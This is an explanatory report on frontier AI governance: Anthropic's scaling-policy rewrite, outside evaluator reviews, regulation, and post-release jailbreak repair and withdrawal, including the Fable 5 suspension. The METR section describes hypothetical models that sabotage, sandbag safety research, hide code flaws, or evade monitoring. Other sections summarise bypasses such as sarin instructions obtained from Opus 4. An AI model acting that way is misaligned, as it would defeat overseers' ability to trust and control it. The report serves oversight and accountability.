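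Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down. That could have severely damaged the company, and he saw little public benefit in it. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable call.

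He was well placed to notice the pressure, though he also used it to argue for the rewrite he led. His judgment that the pressure did no harm is weaker evidence, since people under pressure are poor judges of whether it has affected them.

The public record is consistent with his account but does not prove it. In May 2025, when the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as over the threshold without having established that it was. No adequate safeguards existed for the higher thresholds, and Anthropic continued to find that its models had not reached them.

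On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. It did part of this work anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for its more capable models. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy.

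### Pause, use the escape clause or drop the commitment

Williams and Freund see three choices that Anthropic had if it could not provide adequate safeguards in time.

It could keep the commitment and pause. In Anthropic's view, it would then fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic could keep the commitment and invoke the escape clause. But the clause applied only if Anthropic itself added little to the risk, so the company would have an incentive to argue that it added little even when that wasn't true.

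The company could instead drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures. Williams and Freund prefer this because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company will not follow. They first reacted rather negatively, but changed their minds largely because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

Their preference depends on their prediction that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, which meant there was little protection to lose. Someone who thought there was a one in four chance of a pause might reasonably want to keep the commitment. Dropping it also doesn't remove Anthropic's incentive to call its own share of the risk small, since it can make the same argument in a Risk Report. The policy at least requires more people to approve the argument there.

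Williams and Freund have their own reservations about the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their policies without publishing more in return. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

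Anthropic could also have kept the old policy until it had to choose. Karnofsky rejected this because staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from. He also feared that a last-minute change would teach other companies to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He does not expect a pause by Anthropic alone to persuade governments to act, because the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous.

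### The case that Anthropic broke its promises

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that if Anthropic was not going to keep its promises, it was right to say so in advance. But he argues that Anthropic still broke those promises, and that people had relied on them.

His main evidence is what Anthropic's staff told others. In 2023, a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions under which it "commits to pausing" were very clear, and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to Habryka, some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Hubinger has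 since said that he was describing the policy's conditions for pausing, not promising that they would never change.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, says that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. He says they also used the commitments to argue for voluntary policies when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. He adds that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavorable.

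Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed for revision and had an escape clause. The first point is correct, though Mowshowitz notes that the original text set a stricter standard for changes than Anthropic later applied. The escape clause is a weaker defense because Anthropic did not invoke it. The clause let Anthropic relax the commitment only if a competitor had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic dropped the commitment without waiting for that situation.

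Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, says staff had wide access to early discussions of a similar policy by January 2025. The public commitment therefore stood for about a year while people inside the company worked on replacing it. Thomas supports the new policy, but he concedes that Anthropic and many of its employees, including himself, showed poor judgment in making the old one sound much more ironclad than it was.

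Several critics do not think Anthropic should have paused merely because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right, but he wants the company held accountable for promising it. Mowshowitz gives a practical reason for accountability, which is that public anger at a broken commitment was the main thing that enforced it. If a company can break one commitment without consequences, its next one is worth little. He wants Anthropic to say that it "intends" to do things rather than that it has "committed" to them.

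Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for it to stop training models. Chris Painter of METR thought the change reflected how far risk assessment methods had fallen behind the models. He worried that without a tripwire, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

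On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. This was the kind of threshold that critics had in mind.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. In the second case, automated research must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together bring a 9-fold gain in a normal year, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

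*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the statement changed over two weeks. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card in which it judged that model to be below the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

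The policy did not require Anthropic to stop anything. It listed work for the company to do:

- pursue ambitious research on security against the strongest attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for threats from staff or from the models themselves
- test its models systematically for dangerous goals and behavior
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties together
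- report on this work in Risk Reports that outsiders review.

The recommendations for the whole industry go much further. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even state-backed users and thieves, or employees with the highest level of access, could not use its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

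The November statement was about models still to come, which Anthropic's conditional promise to delay may cover. But the promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Anthropic has not said that it has this evidence.

Anthropic said that it was still assessing the data and its implications and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by November 12, and he mentions no delay to any model. Some of the listed work had already begun, including the security research launched by April. The share sale continued, with the company and some existing shareholders offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17.

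In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* that METR later estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the original filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

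The declaration gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Anthropic did not have to pause when it announced that it had met the threshold, and it relied on a forecast instead of waiting for proof. Under the old policy, it would have had a strong reason to wait.

Even without the pause, the assessment was not easy to trust. In August, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

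This threshold is also an unusual test of the incentive because Anthropic had reasons to declare it that would not have applied to biological weapons. A company gains nothing by announcing that its model can help make weapons, but investors may welcome news that its research is accelerating. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company selling shares can also be sued for leaving out important facts.

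Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, and it required safeguards that Karnofsky thought were unachievable without something close to a pause. Anthropic removed the commitment in February and announced less than nine months later that it had met the new threshold. If the old policy had still been in force, the company would have had to pause, justify using the escape clause, or determine that it had not yet met the old threshold.

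## Who judges that the condition has been met

Under either policy, Anthropic would have made that judgment about its own model. In most cases a developer writes the standard for its safeguards, tests its own model against it, and gives itself permission to release. Outsiders supply some of the evidence. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let several outside groups work inside the companies, but none of them has a vote on a release.

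### How the companies decide

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case for release | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Staff, who report to an internal Safety Advisory Group that then makes a recommendation | Staff, who write a safety case if the model has reached a critical capability level |
| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An internal governance body |
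| Who else can object | Staff, through an anonymous channel; in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | No outside body |
| What the public sees | A system card at release, and a Risk Report every three to six months | A system card at release | A model card, and for some models a report under the framework |

Anthropic's anonymous channel is for reporting possible violations of the policy. An employee who thinks a release is too dangerous may have no violation to report, because the policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Still, version 3.0 gave full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, so many people could notice a weak argument. (Version 3.4 changed which staff see them.)

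OpenAI's committee is the closest thing to an outside veto at any of the three companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release. The chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University rather than an employee. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and a release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. Outside testers have less power, since OpenAI says only that their input helps "inform" its decisions.

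Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a separate schedule from its model releases, so the fullest account of a model's risk may appear well after the model does. For example, the report covering the period of Fable 5's release came out in mid-August, about two months after the release.

Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required an outside review of a Risk Report only if it covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considered the report significantly redacted. Anthropic argued that no well-established organizations existed to do more. Williams and Freund replied that promising to work with such organizations would help create them. Anthropic made such a promise about seven months after the policy took effect.

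### METR's October 2026 review

METR's October 20 review covers the August Risk Report's section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic is concerned that a model with wide access to an organization's systems could tamper with those systems, or with the organization's decisions, in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Such a model might hold back effort on safety research or hide a flaw in code for a later model to exploit.

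Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses risk as of July 15, concentrating on Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased system that was slightly more capable overall. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the methods Anthropic uses to watch them. Much of the later argument depends on this claim, because Anthropic repeatedly reasons that if it hasn't seen a certain kind of misbehavior, that misbehavior is probably absent or rare. Not having seen it is good evidence only if the models couldn't have hidden it. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment and included the result in the report.

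Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". The three METR researchers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not have the much wider access that Anthropic had announced for METR five days earlier. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

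METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

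A company can justify releasing a model by showing that the model lacks a dangerous capability or that safeguards can contain the capability. METR's agreement supports the first justification much better than the second. This difference matters when the company trains a stronger model.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model is capable of serious sabotage, a 1 in 10 chance that a capable model would try it, and a 1 in 2 chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. With these invented figures, the risk is:

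1/100 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

The company then trains a model that is 80 percent likely to be capable of sabotage and changes nothing else, so the risk rises to 1 in 25. To bring it back to 1 in 2,000, the monitoring could miss only 1 attempt in 160. A reviewer could have correctly judged the first model's risk to be low without learning whether the monitoring would ever be that good.

A permission based on limited capability therefore has to be justified again for each stronger model. METR assessed the models of mid-July, but Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 before the review came out, and it released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks afterward.

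The review does not cover safeguards against weapons misuse, where tests of the classifiers provide better evidence. But Anthropic had made a mistake there too. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company found a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

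### METR's other reviews

METR started with a trial run in 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published two versions of its review because Anthropic was revising the report.

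METR was more critical in May. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR again published an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. Outside criticism can evidently improve the case for a release, but by then Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months.

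In November METR returned to the subject with much better access, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, is a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable justification, since publishing the evidence might itself have added to the danger.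 But because of the redactions, readers who once had to trust Anthropic's judgment now have to trust METR's, and METR says the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies.

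Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work under these terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can redact material in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November study of research speed, however, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

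OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire. Apollo Research and Transluce study how models misbehave, and Goodfire studies models' inner workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the agreements' terms, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes others.

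| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks on site | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
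| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Records and saved versions of the model from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers working with OpenAI's staff | It will publish some findings, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it can publish something an employee said, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and will report which requests OpenAI refused. These rights let readers see roughly where the gaps are, but a gap could still be in an important place. For example, if Transluce found a serious problem in an unreleased model, it would have to leave it out of its public report, although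 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would receive the complete version.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks well of all four groups but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. He considers Goodfire's role close to contract work.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google also gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to its most capable internal models for a trial assessment. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI did the same.

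None of the published terms allows an evaluator to block a release. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the company and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline an audit.

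It is fair to criticize METR for being close to the companies it reviews, but its reviews have not been flattering. The objection that it lacks authority is harder to answer. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can give a bank orders, whereas METR can only publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

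Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is little to audit yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on outside evaluations, would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. The November redactions are a setback for this approach.

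### What laws require

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to have a safety policy and follow it, but let the developers decide whether to release a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created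 an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

Such a law makes it harder for a company to ignore its own policy, but it does much less about a weak policy, because a company that promises little can easily comply.

A company can also choose which promises to put in the document that the law enforces. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calls it weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. The state's power to penalize Anthropic for breaking its framework presumably covers only this document, so Anthropic could break a stricter promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy without facing the same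 penalty.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to regulating release. Companies that sign it must send the EU's AI Office their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They do not have to wait for the AI Office to agree before releasing a model, but the EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, allows the European Commission to fine a developer or order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

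No outsider has to approve a model before one of these companies releases it, but governments can intervene afterward, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Calvin doubts that Anthropic's lobbying matches this recommendation. He says a draft federal bill that the company shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a release. Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

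### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 3, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

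The accord could give auditors a common standard, which the embedded evaluators lack. But a standard for internal controls may cover only how a company should reach its decisions, and leave the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to check a company against except its own policies.

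## What happens when safeguards are bypassed after release

A company approves a model before the public has had a chance to attack it. After the release, many more people try to bypass the safeguards, and some succeed. If the safeguards were the reason the company allowed the release, it should reconsider that decision when they fail.

How far a bypass undermines permission to deploy depends on whether the company must meet the condition once or continuously. "No release without the safeguards" could apply only on launch day, but the danger lasts as long as the model is available, so a continuing condition makes more sense. Even then, a single bypass need not end the permission. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it expected people to discover new jailbreaks, and under the standard it should repair them promptly. It is hard to say how bad a bypass must be before a repair is not enough.

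### From a patch to a withdrawal

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for IAPS, adapted the methods companies use against cyberattacks to AI models that prove dangerous after release. Their options range from blocking one user to destroying the model. The main ones, from mildest to most severe, are:

| Response | Speed | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the safeguard | Often 1 to 10 days, but weeks to months for a fundamental flaw | The bypass works until the patch is ready, and the patch may block more harmless requests |
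| Suspend accounts | Immediate, once the company has identified the user | The attacker may open another account or pass on the method |
| Restrict a feature or field | Fast, if the company already has a filter for it | People with legitimate work in that field lose the model's help |
| Limit access to vetted users | Fast, if the company already has a list of them | Most customers lose the model, and an attacker may break into a vetted account |
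| Withdraw the model | Within a day | Products that depend on the model stop working, and customers move to competitors |

The patching times are Anthropic's 2025 estimates. The withdrawal time is how long Anthropic took to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026.

A company can combine these responses. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, a company finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem. The paper recommends a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

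Withdrawing a model is disruptive mainly because other companies build products on it. If a hospital or a power company suddenly lost a model it relied on, people could die. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and customers to agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. If a contract promises a minimum level of service, they also want it to make an exception for emergencies, because otherwise a developer might restore a dangerous model to avoid breaking the contract.

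One concern is that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more products come to depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it. More recently, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its internal use of a long-running model after monitoring revealed behavior that earlier tests had missed. No outside customers depended on that model either.

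Restricting a model in one field is less disruptive than withdrawing it, but the burden falls on people who work in that field. Many biologists with harmless questions had to use a weaker model until Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology blocks in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

All these responses depend on developers noticing the problem. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the IAPS list and adds that developers need continuous logging and monitoring, as well as thresholds for deciding when to act.

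### How Anthropic finds and repairs jailbreaks

Under ASL-3, Anthropic's methods for finding jailbreaks include a bug bounty, which paid $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2025. Jailbreaks that worked on more questions and gave better answers earned more. Anthropic calculated that the top payment would come to $520 an hour if a skilled person needed about 50 hours.

The 50-hour figure comes from a public challenge Anthropic ran on earlier classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question about chemical weapons, only four did so on all eight questions. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. A bounty gives people like these a good reason to report what they find. It does little to deter someone who wants a weapon, so it works only if an honest participant finds the jailbreak first.

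Offline monitoring can catch jailbreaks that nobody reports, and Anthropic can also use it to measure how often the classifier guards fail. But it relies on stored records, and there have presumably been fewer of these since September 2026, when Anthropic exempted eligible business customers from its 30-day data retention.

Anthropic's quick repair method trains a classifier on machine-written variations of a known jailbreak. Anthropic tested it on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, divided by date. Training on variations of the older attacks cut the success rate of the newer ones from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions, with the rate on one set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9 percent to 21.5 percent.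 Anthropic expects some future attacks to defeat this method entirely.

Fixing a jailbreak protects people only if Anthropic notices and fixes it before an attacker has got enough help. Anthropic assumed that a novice building a weapon would need weeks or months of help. Suppose the novice needs six weeks, and Anthropic notices the jailbreak after three days and fixes it ten days later. The novice loses access after 13 days, having got less than a third of the help they need. If the flaw is fundamental and the repair takes two months, the novice has time to finish.

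The assumption is reasonable for biological weapons, but it has two weaknesses. First, the promised repair times start only when Anthropic learns of the problem. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, during which the ability to train a new classifier quickly would not have helped.

The other weakness is that the assumption does not carry over to hacking. Anthropic's Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in Windows, so an attacker who bypassed the safeguards for one afternoon might get everything they needed. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for reporting jailbreaks. It promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

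### Two weeks of repair or one day of suspension

Suppose that 20 malicious people a day use a bypass, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is then:

20 × 1/100,000 × $100 billion = $20 million a day

In an example with invented figures, a careful repair takes two weeks, and suspending the model costs the company and its customers $50 million a day. The company could also suspend the model for one day and install a crude filter. The filter stops the bypass, but it blocks so many harmless requests that it costs $5 million a day until the careful repair is ready.

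| Response | Expected harm from the bypass | Cost of lost service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running during the repair | $280 million | $0 | $280 million |
| Suspend it for one day, then use the crude filter for 13 days | $0 | $115 million | $115 million |
| Suspend it for the full two weeks | $0 | $700 million | $700 million |

The one-day suspension is best here only because the company can build the crude filter in a day. Without the filter, the company would have to choose between keeping the model running and a long suspension, and keeping it running would be better unless the expected harm exceeded $50 million a day.

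If every attacker needed three weeks of help, a two-week gap would be too short for any of them, and the company could reasonably keep the model running while it worked on a fix. If one answer were enough, much of the harm might occur before the company knew about the bypass. Noticing the bypass five days late would add $100 million to every row.

The company loses revenue every day the model is suspended, but most of the $280 million would fall on people outside it. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore keep a model running too often, even if it estimates the risk honestly.

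### Bypasses of Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's models

Soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, Adam Gleave, head of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reported that a colleague had bypassed its safeguards in six hours and obtained more than 15 pages of instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent. Gleave had asked other AI models to judge the instructions, and their judgments are weaker evidence than a chemist's assessment or a laboratory test.

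At the time, Anthropic's classifier guards covered only biological weapons, so the bypass revealed more about the gaps in their coverage than about how well they worked. Anthropic continued to sell Opus 4.

In October 2025, NBC News tested several OpenAI models with a publicly known jailbreak. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biological capability, refused every harmful request. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that ChatGPT switched to when users reached their GPT-5 limit, complied about half the time. OpenAI kept both models available. A smaller model may know too little to be very dangerous, but the test shows that switching users to one can also weaken the safeguards.

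### The suspension of Fable 5

People began attacking Fable 5's safeguards at once. According to Europa Press's *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026), a cybersecurity researcher took less than 48 hours to get past the filters and extract manuals for cyberattacks and chemical processes.

Researchers at Amazon reported another bypass that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government learned of this report and ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) calls the jailbreak disputed.

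The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It called for restricting only some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality themselves.

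Anthropic obeyed but argued that the order was a mistake. It said that the government's letter gave no details and that the demonstration it had seen showed only a few minor, known flaws. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it.

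This is a strong argument about marginal risk if the tests are right, because an attacker gains little from bypassing Fable 5's safeguards to do something a weaker model will do anyway. The government may have had other reasons, but Anthropic's account of the letter does not include any.

Anthropic also said that government recalls over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. It is probably right about this too. But a company that opposes withdrawing a model over a narrow bypass should be able to say what kind of bypass would justify withdrawal.

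The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations on June 26. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, with a slightly narrower permission because of its additional classifier.

### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a scale for judging how severe a jailbreak is. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
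- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people can find or learn the technique.

Amazon's bypass would score low on the first of these if weaker models can do the same things. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 minor. It had designed its classifiers with a large safety margin, so they also blocked many requests that were probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets answers to some of those requests but not to the dangerous ones.

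The manuals that Europa Press describes sound worse than that. They may have contained nothing beyond an ordinary textbook, or they may have given an attacker real help. It takes an expert to tell the difference, and Anthropic made this judgment about its own product.

Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which should make it harder for one company to rate jailbreaks of its own models leniently. Those three companies also sell access to Claude, so they have some interest in keeping it available, though Amazon's researchers reported the June bypass.

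The proposed scale ranks jailbreaks but does not set a score at which a company must withdraw a model. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Even in that case, the stated response is to begin preliminary fixes, which could include a suspension, but Anthropic does not promise one.

### Whether any rule requires withdrawal

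Anthropic's policy used to have such a rule. It appeared in version 2.2, which was in force when the company released Opus 4, under the heading "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". If Anthropic could not provide the safeguards a model needed, it would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model in a dangerous field. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold.

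This was a real trigger, although Anthropic decided when it applied. The safeguards report from the same month is less definite. It lists possible responses to excessive public jailbreaks, such as extra layers of defense, larger classifiers and higher bounties, but describes them as illustrations "rather than commitments". It mentions "costly remediations" but does not list suspension or withdrawal.

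Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has no section on restricting deployment. A serious, lasting bypass would presumably break Anthropic's remaining promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic might not have to pause, given the ambiguity Williams and Freund found in version 3.0.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if the company finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, it reviews whether its safeguards are still sufficient. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also provides for updating a model's safety case and safeguards after release. A review under either framework could lead the company to withdraw the model, but neither framework specifies a finding that would require it to. OpenAI plans to revise its framework, which could change this.

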